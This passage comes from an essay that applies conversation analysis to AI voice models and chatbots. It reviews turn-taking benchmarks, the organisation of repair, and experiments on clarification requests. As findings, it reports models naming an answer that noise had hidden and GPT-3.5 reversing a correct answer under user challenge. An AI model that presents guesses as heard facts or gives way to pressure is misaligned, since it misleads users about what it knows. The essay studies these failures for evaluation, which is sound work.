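Moshi responds quickly, but it also responds at nearly every pause. GPT-Realtime seldom takes the turn during a pause and always responds when the speaker finishes, but only after a delay of a second and a half. Its turn-over rate on the backchannel clips was 0, the best possible score, but only because it said almost nothing during them.

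People don't get perfect scores either. In the French calls, they took the turn in almost a fifth of the pauses. By the benchmark's count, they also failed to take it at almost a quarter of turn ends, presumably because many of their replies were as short as a backchannel. They took 1.6 seconds to respond after an interruption, while PersonaPlex took a third of a second on the same clips. Soltani and Boulianne also used recordings in which a hidden human operator played a hotel-booking system. A language model rated the operator's responses to interruptions 2.8 out of 5 and those of a simple French voice agent that took more than four seconds to respond 3.5.

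How Soltani and Boulianne selected their clips helps to explain the human score for pauses. In the telephone calls, they treated one person's words as a single turn unless a silence of more than two seconds separated them, and any silence longer than 0.7 seconds within that turn could become a pause clip. If a speaker finishes a sentence, waits for a second and a half, and then starts another, the benchmark treats the silence as a pause within the turn, where taking the turn is an error. Under the 1974 rules, the end of the first sentence was a TRP, so anyone could have started there. The test distinguishes pauses within a turn from gaps after it by who spoke next, so it can't identify an opportunity to speak that the listener let pass.

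Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Kim reran version 1.0 in *DiffuPlex* (2026) and found that PersonaPlex took the turn in 34 per cent of pauses in real speech, about half the published rate. Soltani and Boulianne got a similarly low figure, 30 per cent, for real and synthetic pauses together. Moshi's turn-over rate on backchannel clips fell from 1.00 to 0.58 in Kim's run. A difference of 0.3 between models in two papers may therefore mean little. Readers also need to check whether a higher score is better, because *D2* (2026), which presents another family of full-duplex models, reports pause handling as 100 minus the turn-over rate. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) warns that FD-Bench is a separate series with a confusingly similar name.

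### When someone talks over the model

Full-Duplex-Bench version 1.5 tests how a voice model handles other speech that begins while it is talking. In its four scenarios, the user interrupts, the user gives a backchannel, the user talks to someone else, or people talk in the background. The model should respond to the interruption and keep talking in the other three. The benchmark classifies what the model says after the overlap as a response to the other speech, a resumption of what it was saying, or one of two categories for unclear cases. It also measures how long the model takes to stop talking and to begin a response.

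Conversation analysts have long distinguished overlap that competes for the turn from overlap that doesn't, and these scenarios test whether voice models can do the same. The published results, for models that are now old, show two kinds of error. GPT-4o Realtime stopped within about a quarter of a second in every scenario, as quickly for a "yeah" as for a real interruption. It then resumed after 70 per cent of backchannels, but it responded to more than 90 per cent of side conversations and background speech as if they were addressed to it. Gemini Live carried on after 99 per cent of side conversations and 93 per cent of backchannels, but also after 55 per cent of genuine interruptions.

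OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1, its full-duplex model, scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, with large gains in response time and in reactions to overlapping speech. OpenAI ran both models itself, presumably under the same conditions, so this comparison is safer than one between papers. But a single score doesn't separate waiting through pauses, giving backchannels and yielding, so an improvement in one could hide a decline in another. According to *One Model Talks Another One Thinks*, people in an OpenAI test preferred GPT-Live-1 to ChatGPT's previous voice mode 75.7 per cent of the time. They may have preferred it as much for better answers as for better timing, since it also did far better on difficult science questions.

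OpenAI's announcement also quotes the chief technology officer of Yelp, which uses the model to answer calls to restaurants, as saying that callers now speak in "fuller, more natural sentences". This is a testimonial in an advertisement, but it describes how people treat the machine, which is the kind of evidence conversation analysts look for. Anyone with the recordings could check it by comparing the length of callers' turns before and after Yelp began using the model.

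GPT-Live-1 is no longer the newest of these models. LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, from October 2026.

### What counts as an interruption

*Talking Turns* tries to judge voice systems by what people do in conversation rather than by a designer's opinion. It uses a judge model, trained on recorded American telephone calls, to score whether a system spoke, paused or gave a backchannel where people would have. The systems tested did little better than chance on backchannels, and none could reliably tell when a turn had ended. Like TurnGPT, however, the judge model can't learn about opportunities to speak that listeners let pass.

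*TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that each earlier benchmark defines backchannels, fillers and interruptions in its own way, and that these definitions don't come from CA. A model may therefore improve its score merely because it suits one benchmark's labels.

They recorded 30 hours of conversation between pairs of voice actors, who knew each other where possible and received a topic but no instructions about interrupting or overlapping. Three people labelled every stretch of speech, and a label stood if at least two agreed. These are the main definitions:

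- An end of turn is the point where one speaker stops and the other takes over. If the same speaker resumes, the silence is a mid-turn pause.
- An interruption takes the turn from the current speaker away from a TRP.
- A backchannel is a sound from the listener that doesn't claim the turn, however long it lasts.

Failed attempts to interrupt are a separate category. Nobody can tell at the start whether an attempt will succeed, so reacting to a failed one neither raises nor lowers a system's score.

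Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems, from a simple loudness detector to Gemini 3.1 Live. They measured the share of real events each system caught, the share of false alarms, and the delay. Voice activity projection, which predicts who will be talking over the next moments, gave the best results among systems that kept false alarms down. It caught 84.5 per cent of turn ends with a median delay of 368 ms, and it wrongly marked 5.5 per cent of mid-turn pauses as endings. OpenAI's silence-based detector caught 95.5 per cent of turn ends but also responded to more than half of the pauses, much as the clinic's timer did. Gemini caught 66 per cent of turn ends with very few false alarms, and its delay of 1.2 seconds includes the time it needed to produce a reply. The ranking is not quite fair, because Jiang and colleagues trained some of the predictors on another 104 hours of conversation labelled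 in the same way and tested the commercial tools as they were.

For interruptions, the results depended on the type of conversation:

| Type of conversation | Backchannels per minute | False interruptions, OpenAI's silence-based detector | False interruptions, voice activity projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 5.2 | 54% | 13% |
| Task-oriented | 5.0 | 54% | 12% |
| Narrative | 4.8 | 45% | 9% |
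| Instructional | 4.3 | 43% | 9% |
| Collaborative | 4.0 | 39% | 12% |
| Argumentative | 3.1 | 38% | 9% |

Every system that Jiang and colleagues scored on interruptions had a higher false-alarm rate in casual talk than in arguments. They attribute this to backchannels, which are common in casual talk and sound just like interruptions when they begin. But the number of backchannels can't fully explain the difference, because the rate is the share of backchannels and other harmless sounds that a system mistook for interruptions. The mix of harmless sounds is a more likely explanation, since more of them are words in casual talk, while in arguments more of them are coughs and noises, which a detector can easily dismiss.

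A voice agent can avoid mistaking an "mm-hm" for an interruption by waiting to hear more. Voice activity projection detected 94.5 per cent of interruptions, with a median delay of almost a second. People in the recordings who lost the turn to an interruption took longer to give way, talking for a median of 1.48 seconds before they stopped. An agent that goes silent within a fifth of a second is faster than people are, and it will often stop for an "mm-hm".

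Excluding interruptions, people started speaking a median of 151 ms before the current speaker finished, and no system with an acceptable false-alarm rate came close to matching this. However, these pairs of speakers overlapped often, in 64 per cent of speaker changes compared with 43 per cent in an older collection of telephone calls.

Unlike earlier benchmarks, TurnBench defines interruptions by reference to TRPs. But like Full-Duplex-Bench, it counts a silence at a TRP as a mid-turn pause if the same speaker continues. Under that rule, the listeners Umair and de Ruiter worked with would have been scored as raising many false alarms. Jiang and colleagues also couldn't score full-duplex models on interruptions, because they couldn't ensure that the model would be talking when an interruption came.

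### What the speaker was doing

A silence after "Is Thursday free?" calls for an answer, but one after "Why do I bother?" may not. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) object that earlier benchmarks ignore this difference and so reward models for answering everything quickly. Their benchmark, TACT, has 9,728 episodes, which annotators sorted by what the speaker seemed to be doing: seeking an immediate answer, inviting reflection, asking rhetorically, holding the turn, inviting a backchannel or other help, or abandoning the turn. People responded within a second in 78 per cent of the episodes where the speaker sought an immediate answer, 12 per cent of those where the speaker invited reflection, and 7 per cent of the rhetorical ones.

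The timing score compares the moment when the model starts with the times when people start in that kind of episode:

```
score = 1 − (1/W) · ∫ w(t) · (P(t) − A(t))² dt
```

P(t) is the proportion of people who would have started by time t, and A(t) is 0 until the model starts and 1 afterwards. The weight w(t) is largest around the times when people usually start, and W is the total weight. The integral runs from two seconds before the end of the turn to five seconds after it. If the model is still silent after one second and 80 per cent of people would have started by then, that moment adds 0.64 times its weight to the penalty. If only 10 per cent would have started, it adds 0.01 times its weight. When annotators disagreed about what the speaker was doing, the score uses a mixture of the corresponding distributions. Separate scores cover the length of the response and any disruptive overlap.

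On TACT's combined scale from 0 to 1, people scored 0.86. The best of eleven systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, and a system that never responded scored 0.18. Moshi came second when Shamsaie and Modarressi scored the systems in the style of Full-Duplex-Bench 1.0, but tenth on TACT because it answered rhetorical and reflective turns as quickly as other turns. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rose from seventh to second when its setting for longer thinking was on, but it took more than twice as long to reply. The systems also rarely came in early when a speaker invited a backchannel. People did so before the end of the turn 63 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for PersonaPlex and less than 6 per cent for the other systems.

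People's ratings of the same behaviour correlated more strongly with TACT (a rank correlation of 0.81) than with the older style of scoring (0.46). This is good evidence that the meaning of a silence depends on the action before it, as conversation analysts have argued. However, the formula is flawed because it compares a single starting time with the whole human distribution, so a model that always started at the median time would outscore people, whose starting times vary.

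The labels are also open to question. Shamsaie and Modarressi describe them as estimates of the speaker's hidden intent, but analysts using the next-turn proof procedure make no claims about hidden intent. The annotators heard the other person's response before choosing a label, so the label partly reflects the response it later helps to score.

*Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem, but it covers a behaviour that the other tests leave out. Earlier benchmarks test whether a speaker stops or carries on when someone else talks. People often keep the turn but change what they are saying. In one of the recordings, a speaker searches for a name, the listener supplies it, and the speaker finishes the name and goes on talking about it.

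Lu and colleagues took moments like this from unscripted conversations and played PersonaPlex up to two minutes of the conversation before each one. Just before the listener spoke, PersonaPlex took over the speaker's part for ten seconds while the listener's recording kept playing. A language model then used transcripts to classify what the original speaker and PersonaPlex had each done.

| The listener's contribution | Speaker | Carried on unchanged | Adapted | Yielded |
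|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help, such as a missing word or a correction (66 cases) | People | 23% | 68% | 9% |
| | PersonaPlex | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Interruption (61 cases) | People | 15% | 46% | 39% |
| | PersonaPlex | 16% | 33% | 51% |

Lu and colleagues found that people yielded to only 39 per cent of interruptions, whereas Full-Duplex-Bench counts prompt yielding as success. More often, people answered or acknowledged the other person and kept talking. Version 1.5 of the benchmark has no category for this because it treats responding and resuming as alternatives. Lu and colleagues included some failed attempts to interrupt in their count, so the share of yielding would be higher if they had counted only successful interruptions.

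The gap in adaptation is less certain. Reviewers could see what the original speaker did next when they decided whether a contribution was help or an interruption, which probably inflates the human figure of 68 per cent. The classifier agreed with a human reviewer on only 69 per cent of the responses it labelled as adapted. That label also covers everything from a passing "yeah" to a real change of content, so the test doesn't distinguish between using a correction and merely noticing it. The comparison also involves only one model and leaves out the many cases where it had fallen silent rather than already being in the middle of talking.

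Good timing also depends on the occasion. A tutor may need to interrupt a mistake that a counsellor would let pass. *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a model an explicit instruction, such as to interrupt if the user contradicts an earlier statement, and tests whether it complies. It reuses many of its synthetic conversations with different instructions, so that a model that always behaves the same way can't pass every test. Across 912 tests, the best of six systems, Google's Gemini, complied 64.4 per cent of the time. No system interrupted as instructed in more than 12 per cent of cases.

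Tang and colleagues also ran the tests without the instructions, which shows how far a good score depends on following them. PersonaPlex carried on through 90 per cent of the user's backchannels when told to, and through almost as many without the instruction. For Gemini, the instruction raised the success rate for giving backchannels from 7.5 to 50 per cent. It succeeded every time the user checked whether it was paying attention, but never when it was instructed to give a backchannel at the end of a clause, where human listeners often give one. These tests allow for different ways of taking turns in different activities, but the user's side is scripted, so it doesn't change when the model's timing is odd.

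### Meetings with several speakers

When more than two people talk, they also have to settle who goes next. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) used recordings of four-person design meetings. After each utterance, people and models predicted whom the speaker was addressing and who would speak next. The second prediction also showed whether they expected the speaker to change. Twelve people watched two of the meetings on video, in segments of about five minutes.

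People identified the addressee correctly 66.6 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also received the video, did so 61.4 per cent of the time. When predicting whether the speaker would change, people were right 75.0 per cent of the time and Gemini 69.8 per cent, while always predicting a change would have scored 64.6 per cent. At naming the next speaker, people scored 60.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model that had only the transcript, scored higher.

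The language model got much of its advantage from the transcript. It had access to the earlier conversation at every step, while the people had to remember it. On the full set of ten meetings, the model's score for predicting the next speaker fell from 51.1 to 36.9 without the earlier utterances. The score improved as the researchers supplied more of them, up to about 40 utterances. Predicting a change of speaker depended mainly on the last few utterances. The people were also not native speakers of English, which may have lowered their scores.

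A speaker can select who goes next by looking at them, and the models had trouble using this cue. When Fukuda and colleagues added written labels showing where the speaker was looking, Qwen's next-speaker score rose from 51.1 to 67.7. Gemini had video of the participants' faces, yet it did better at this task when the researchers removed both sound and video. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may make better use of video.

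The score for the next speaker covers only the moments when the speaker changed. In a real meeting, a participant first has to judge whether the speaker will change, which is the task at which people did better. The score also doesn't distinguish between answering a question, which rule 1a requires, and jumping in first, which rule 1b only allows. An assistant in a meeting needs that distinction, because it should always answer a question addressed to it but should often let others take an open turn. The video also stopped after every utterance, so nobody in the experiment had to decide when to start speaking.

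## How misunderstandings are repaired, and who does the work with a chatbot

People who take turns smoothly still mishear each other, forget names and misunderstand remarks. They share the work of repairing these problems, and conversation analysts have described in detail how they divide it. In the chatbot conversations that researchers have examined so far, users did most of this work.

### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

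*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses the word "repair" rather than "correction" because people often repair talk that contains no mistake. One speaker in the paper says "the bell r- the doorbell rang", although "bell" was accurate. Searching for a name also counts as repair, even though the speaker hasn't said anything wrong yet. Meanwhile, many real mistakes pass without comment. Any piece of talk can become a trouble source, but only if somebody treats it as a problem.

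After the trouble source comes the initiation, which signals that there is a problem, and then the completion, which solves it. Some repairs fail and never get that far. The person who initiates a repair need not be the one who completes it, so there are four combinations:

| Who initiates | Who completes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | "this year, I mean this quarter" |
| The speaker | The listener | The speaker can't think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan". |
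| The listener | The speaker | Dan confirms that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan says "Well he was." |
| The listener | The listener | One speaker says "playing around", and the other changes it to "fooling around". |

Speakers repair their own talk far more often than listeners do it for them. Schegloff and colleagues explain this by the fact that the speaker gets the first chance to fix a problem, during the turn or just after it. Listeners rarely interrupt to point out a problem, and they often wait a little longer than usual after the turn ends, which gives the speaker another chance. In a recording of children playing tag, a boy counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten", and the others let him finish before one of them asks "Eleven?"

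A listener who knows the right word usually points out the wrong one and lets the speaker correct it. When Ken says that somebody likes "that waider over there", Al asks "Wait-er?" and Ken replies "Waitress, sorry." The 1977 paper calls this pattern a preference for self-correction. "Preference" here refers to how conversation is organised, not what anyone would like. People who do correct someone else tend to soften it, as in "Quail, I think", and the other person may well take a correction as disagreement. Anyone who understood a remark well enough to correct it could have answered it instead, so the correction looks like a deliberate choice.

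Schegloff and colleagues suggest a likely exception, which is that parents seem to correct young children more freely, and people may do the same with anyone who is still learning. A chatbot receptionist that corrected every slip would therefore irritate people, but this might be reasonable in a language tutor.

### From "huh?" to "you mean Friday?"

Listeners can initiate repair in several ways, which differ in how precisely they locate the problem. Suppose a patient tells a receptionist, "I need to move my appointment to Friday."

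| The receptionist says | What the patient learns | What the patient has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Huh?" | Something in the last turn was a problem | Work out what it was, and probably repeat everything |
| "When?" | The problem is the day | Give the day again |
| "Move it to when?" | The problem is the day, and the rest was clear | Give the day again |
| "Friday?" | The receptionist heard "Friday" but wants to check it | Confirm it or change it |
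| "You mean Friday this week?" | The receptionist has a definite interpretation | Say yes or no |

The formats run from weakest to strongest, and speakers follow this order. One listener in the 1977 recordings starts to repeat a word, "Til-", but breaks off to ask "you mean like a week from tomorrow". Another hears that someone's cousin teaches "there" and asks "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?" The misunderstanding becomes clear only after the last question, when the speaker answers "No".

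*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people elsewhere do the same. The researchers searched 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages from five continents, including Argentine Sign Language, and found 2,053 cases in which a listener initiated repair, an average of one every 1.4 minutes. In all 12 languages, listeners mostly used three basic types: an open request such as "Huh?", a restricted request such as "Who?", and a restricted offer such as "She had a boy?", which the other person only has to confirm. "Huh?" sounds much the same in unrelated languages, according to the review article *Repair*, whereas words like "pardon" belong to particular languages.

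Listeners generally chose the most specific type of repair request they could. An estimated 39 per cent of their requests were open under good conditions, compared with 78 per cent when there was noise and 76 per cent when people had talked at once or the listener was busy with something else. The figure fell to 9 per cent when the trouble source was an answer, perhaps because the person who asked the question had a good idea of what was coming. After an open request failed, only about 17 per cent of the next attempts were open.

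The more specific the listener's request for clarification, the more the listener said and the less the speaker had to say. The request and the speaker's answer together were on average about as long as the original turn, so repair delayed the conversation very little. Dingemanse and colleagues see the listener's extra work as altruistic, since "Huh?" would take less effort. But a specific question also gets the listener a quicker answer, so self-interest could produce much the same pattern.

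The ranking applies readily to chatbots. "Sorry, I didn't understand that. Please rephrase" is a polite "Huh?", which leaves the user to work out what went wrong. The rate of repair is harder to use, because the people in these recordings were often eating or playing games, while a typed message stays on the screen and nobody can talk over it. Still, five minutes of talk among friends would contain three or four requests for repair, so a chatbot that never makes one in a long conversation is probably guessing at times. Written repair may also end differently. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that users of that forum initiate repair widely but often don't complete it.

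### When the reply reveals the misunderstanding

Listeners can ask only about problems they have noticed. When a listener misunderstands without realizing it, the first speaker may learn of the problem from the reply. During a hurricane, a press officer at a civil-defence headquarters asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. The engineer began pointing out shelters. "I don't mean on the shelters," the press officer said, "I mean on the roads."

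Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, calls it third-position repair when a speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the other person's reply has revealed. The misunderstood turn comes first, the reply second and the correction third. The correction typically starts with "no", may reject the wrong interpretation ("I don't mean X"), and then gives the right one ("I mean Y"). If the other person has taken the first turn as a complaint and apologised, the speaker usually accepts the apology before explaining, as in "No, that's okay, I mean".

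A third-position repair gives the other person a second chance to reply. The engineer said "Oh!" and, after a pause, began to name closed roads. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot's next reply likewise responds to the original turn as the user meant it, since an apology alone is not enough.

Occasionally the listener sees the mistake first. A visiting researcher asked a receptionist whether she had a calendar, and she reached for the one on her desk. When he asked for one that hangs on the wall, she said, "Oh, you want one." Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair. He describes third- and fourth-position repair as the last defence that the structure of conversation provides for intersubjectivity, the parties' shared grasp of what they are saying and doing. Up to that point, each new turn is a regular opportunity to catch the problem. Afterwards, the misunderstanding comes to light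 only if the matter happens to come up again.

Speakers don't always correct a misunderstanding when they have the chance. In one phone call, a woman remarked that her sister's husband, Bud, must not have gone golfing. The sister thought the remark was about her and complained that she couldn't go out in a boat for a long time. The first woman sympathised, then asked about Bud's golf as if the question were new. Because she never corrected her sister, counting corrections would miss this misunderstanding.

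Designers of voice systems make a related distinction between non-understanding, where the system finds no usable interpretation, and misunderstanding, where it chooses the wrong one. *System and user strategies to repair conversational breakdowns of spoken dialogue* (2024) notes that misunderstandings are especially hard to detect, because the system gets no signal that its interpretation is wrong. It can respond to a non-understanding with "Sorry?", but for a misunderstanding it usually depends on the user's third-position repair, which it then has to recognise. The smart speaker that cancelled Reeves's calendar entry failed to recognise the repair.

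### A violin and a bottle

Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, examined how ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, handled such corrections. They typed, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." A person unsure which object had broken could have asked, "Which one?" ChatGPT replied that it sounded as if the user had dropped a violin on a bottle "and it broke", expressed sympathy, and remarked that violins are delicate. The opening of this reply resembles a check on understanding, but it repeats the ambiguous "it", so the user has nothing to correct until the remark about violins.

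ChatGPT lets users edit a message and get a fresh reply, so Pütz and Esposito could try several responses to the same misunderstanding. When the user only mentioned small pieces of glass, ChatGPT switched to the bottle and gave safety advice, without acknowledging that it had been talking about the violin. When the user wrote that the bottle had broken and not the violin, ChatGPT apologised and correctly said that the violin had fallen on the bottle and broken it. When the user wrote only that "the other thing" had broken and left glass everywhere, ChatGPT also apologised, but it said that somebody had dropped a bottle, although the original message said that the violin had been dropped.

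In each version, the user notices the trouble and supplies what is needed to resolve it. ChatGPT then produces text that fits the new message, often reusing the user's words. Pütz and Esposito conclude that generating text and understanding it are separate abilities, and that chatbots converse well because they have only the first. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people can communicate without sharing thoughts. Each party makes its own sense of what it receives, so a machine that doesn't think can take part as long as people find its replies informative. On this view, ChatGPT was right about the bottle only by accident.

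The examples support the point about who does the repair work, at least for this model and for trouble that the researchers introduced deliberately. They are much weaker evidence for two separate competences. ChatGPT can't have only copied the user's wording, because the message about "the other thing" didn't contain the word "bottle". It must have drawn on the earlier conversation, perhaps helped by the mention of glass. It then got one detail wrong, as people also do.

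The best objection to Pütz and Esposito is that they hold ChatGPT to a stricter test than they apply to people. They accept Schegloff's view that people display their understanding in their next turns, and they cite the view that a conversation can proceed as long as there is no evidence of misunderstanding. By that standard, ChatGPT's reply about the violin landing on the bottle, which they call an accident, displays understanding, and its reply about a dropped bottle displays a partial misunderstanding.

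They could defend the stricter test by pointing out that a pupil who solves a problem in one wording and fails in another hasn't mastered it, and that ChatGPT's replies did vary with the wording of the correction. But this test measures how reliably a system understands, and a better model could pass it. It gives no reason to think a system could become excellent at repair while understanding nothing. Next-turn evidence also doesn't settle what goes on inside the model or whether it experiences understanding, but conversation analysts make no such claims about people either.

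Pütz and Esposito also argue that, strictly speaking, no third-position repair takes place, because the software passes the whole conversation to the model again at every turn and each reply is a fresh start. However, rereading a conversation with the correction included is a good way to reinterpret its first line. Transcripts can't show whether GPT-3.5 did so, because that depends on its internal processing.

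In another of their tests, ChatGPT wrongly said that 9791 was not a prime number, then changed its answer each time the user asked whether it was sure. According to a note at the end of the paper, it later returned to the right answer and stuck to it, and the researchers couldn't talk it into wrong answers on every topic, which suggests that it wasn't merely following the user's lead. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what current models can do.

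### Teaching the user or changing the chatbot

Pütz and Esposito want people to learn a new way of communicating that suits the machine. Doris Dippold of the University of Surrey came to a similar view after studying a text chatbot that the company Spryt made for booking medical screening appointments. She analysed simulated conversations to find out how users responded when the chatbot misunderstood them, and whether their responses helped.

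According to the university's summary, *Upskilling people to interact with bots helps bridge the digital divide* (2023), users often rephrased the question, but this cleared up the trouble only about half the time. Adopting the chatbot's wording worked in over 60 per cent of cases. Restating the purpose of the conversation worked every time, but users did this least often.

This is probably because rephrasing relies on a listener who remembers the first version and notices what has changed. The chatbot had to match each message to a type of request. "Could it be Tuesday instead?" may be clearer to a person than "Can I have the scan on Tuesday?", but it gives the chatbot less to match. A user who starts again with "I want to book a scan" supplies a complete request.

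The figures don't prove that users would do better if they all restated their purpose, because users chose their own methods and may have restated it when the problem was easier to solve. They also restated it less often, so the perfect score may rest on few cases. Chatbots built on large language models depend far less on set phrases, but their users still rephrase. *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model* (Okada, 2024) lists rephrasing among the strategies of non-expert users, who struggled to work out what the system could do.

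Others have tried to shift the work of repair to the chatbot. Alloatti, Di Caro and Bosca (2021), in *Conversation Analysis, Repair Sequences and Human Computer Interaction*, argue that a chatbot can improve without understanding more if it recognises when a conversation has gone off course. They propose labelling users' messages by type and treating some types, such as repetitions and corrections of earlier information, as attempts at repair. Developers could also use the labels to find where a chatbot fails most. But the labels would miss users who let a misunderstanding pass or gave up.

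Alloatti and colleagues would then match the chatbot's response to the user's expertise. An expert might get an explanation of the previous answer, and a novice a menu. They count greetings, typing errors and phrases like "the other thing I said" among the signs of a naive user. People routinely talk to each other this way, and a chatbot that treats it as incompetence still requires the user to adapt.

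Dippold's later work is more practical. In *Improving chatbot design and intent recognition*, Dippold, Mold and Ghosh (2025) used methods from the study of intercultural communication to improve a chatbot that books cervical screening appointments. In autumn 2024, the chatbot's first message included the line "you can chat to me like you would with a real person". The version used from February 2025 replaced this line with a statement that the chatbot can book an appointment with a practice nurse and answer questions about screening. It also asks for a preferred date. Patients learn what to ask for before anything goes wrong, without needing training.

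### ChatGPT as a conversation partner

The most recent evidence concerns spoken conversation. *Developing Interactional Competence in the Era of ChatGPT* (Waring, 2026) compares turn-taking, sequencing and repair in 30 recordings of English learners talking to ChatGPT and 30 of learners talking to proficient speakers, to assess how good a practice partner ChatGPT is. Every conversation started from the same instruction, to act as classmates who meet on a Monday after the weekend.

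ChatGPT's turns always had several parts, mostly full clauses, whereas the human partners also used turns as short as "very exciting". Its timing could also mislead. When one learner described a relaxing weekend with her husband, ChatGPT was silent for 1.8 seconds before saying it sounded "really cozy". Between people, a silence that long would have suggested something less friendly.

Waring found that ChatGPT used a narrow range of actions in sequencing. It typically praised what the learner had said, gave a reason for the praise and asked another question. The human partners also gave praise, but they treated new information as news and asked about things they didn't know. ChatGPT rarely showed that it lacked information. When one learner said that she had known little about Michael Jackson's childhood before seeing a musical about him, ChatGPT responded with its own remarks about how that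 childhood had shaped his music.

This manner leaves little room for repair. When one of the human partners missed a learner's remark about raising children in the town of Stamford, she asked "what was that?" and the learner repeated it more clearly. Waring reports that ChatGPT generally made no such requests. In the clearest example, it asked a learner which opera he or she had seen. The learner said "Moby Dick", which is a real opera. Three seconds later, ChatGPT said that "La Bohème" was a classic and must have been incredible to see live. Waring describes this as "progressivity over intersubjectivity", meaning that ChatGPT moved the conversation forward without making sure that it and the learner understood each other.

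ChatGPT also failed when a learner initiated the repair. After ChatGPT asked about favourite genres, one learner asked what "chanrus" meant and how to spell it. ChatGPT defined and spelled "thriller". A human partner would have looked for the trouble source in their own last turn, where the only word that sounds like "chanrus" is "genres".

Learners who couldn't find a word got less help from ChatGPT than from people. When a learner asked a human partner how to describe the goods in Japanese outlet shops, the partner suggested "it's not new". Another learner told ChatGPT "I like that's-" and then fell silent for three seconds, and it answered "that sounds great". Waring counts this as a failure to provide repair, but a turn detector may have treated the silence as the end of the turn. People may also wait instead of supplying the missing word, given the preference for self-correction, but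 they wouldn't normally praise an unfinished sentence.

Waring presents examples rather than counts, so her comparison doesn't show how often these failures occur. She collected the ChatGPT recordings between April 2025 and April 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-Live, which listens continuously and may handle unfinished turns better.

She also finds benefits for learners, who could talk at length, choose topics and ask ChatGPT to repeat or explain itself, all of which are rare in a classroom. The extra repair work that would annoy a patient trying to book an appointment may be useful practice for a learner, as long as ChatGPT eventually gives the help requested. Waring suggests that teachers train learners to check whether ChatGPT has understood them and to insist that it respond to what they say.

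The cause of the "Moby Dick" failure remains uncertain. Waring rules out mishearing because the two titles sound so different. That reasoning works for human listeners, but speech models can make errors that no person would, and a recording doesn't show how the model interpreted the learner's words. More accurate speech recognition would not help if the model recognized the title correctly and ignored it, but if the title was garbled, the model should have asked the learner to clarify. To distinguish these two causes, researchers have to control the model's input, as they do in experiments on repair.

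## Experiments that measure repair in AI models

An experimenter can remove the uncertainty about the "Moby Dick" recording by covering up a word in the audio before the model receives it. If the model then replies as though it had heard the word, poor speech recognition can't be the cause, because the word wasn't audible. Other experimenters ask ambiguous questions, set problems that have no solution, or challenge the model's answers. Experimenters know in advance where the trouble lies, whereas an analyst of natural recordings has to infer it from what the speakers do.

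### Covering up the answer

*Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that accept speech. It used 1,000 items from each of two collections, one of short conversations and one of longer, acoustically harder recordings. Each item has a question whose answer is in the recording. In one conversation, a speaker who likes Miami asks what the other's favorite city is, and the other says Boston.

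Each recording had two altered copies. In one, noise replaced a minor word such as "you", which left the question answerable. In the other, noise replaced the answer. In the published example, the answer was "Boston". Nobody could tell that from the second copy, but all the models named a city anyway.

Each model receives two scores. C is the percentage of correct answers when the recording is intact or lacks only a minor word. R covers the recordings without the answer. A response earns 1 if it identifies what is missing and asks for it, 0.5 if it is a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 otherwise, and R is the average as a percentage. The EAR score (for "Evaluability Awareness and Repair") is the harmonic mean of the two:

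```
EAR = 2CR / (C + R)

Gemini 2.5, short conversations:  2 × 99.5 × 63.0 / (99.5 + 63.0) = 77.2
Gemini 2.5, longer recordings:    2 × 65.7 × 11.2 / (65.7 + 11.2) = 19.1
```

An ordinary average would give about 81 and 38. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, so a model can't make up for poor repair with good answers, or the reverse. Qwen2-Audio, for example, was cautious enough to get the second-highest R on the short conversations, but it answered only 5.5 per cent of the answerable questions correctly.

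| | C, short | R, short | EAR, short | C, longer | R, longer | EAR, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 65.7 | 11.2 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 14.2 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5 | 37.7 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 10.1 | 15.0 |

Gemini's two results show that a model's high repair score on one kind of material is a poor guide to its score on another. Huang and colleagues think a missing word is harder to notice in a long recording. But four of the seven models, including GPT-4o, had a higher R on the longer recordings, so length can't be the whole explanation. A capable model might also supply some of the missing answers from its training, and the test would count those correct answers as failures to repair.

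How obvious the gap is seems to matter. Covering a longer stretch around the answer substantially raised most models' EAR scores. Telling the models to transcribe the recording before answering had little effect on most of them. A model that asks for repetition only after a long burst of noise will still guess when it misses a single name, which is more likely to happen in a real call.

Different behaviour can produce the same R score. Gemini would score 63.0 if it asked for the missing word 63 per cent of the time and guessed otherwise, or if it asked 26 per cent of the time and gave general refusals in all the other cases. In an example that Huang and colleagues present as a success, noise hides the word "steak" and one model replies that the speaker's favourite food "is not mentioned in the audio". The reply avoids a wrong answer, but someone who had noticed the noise would have said that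 they couldn't make out the word.

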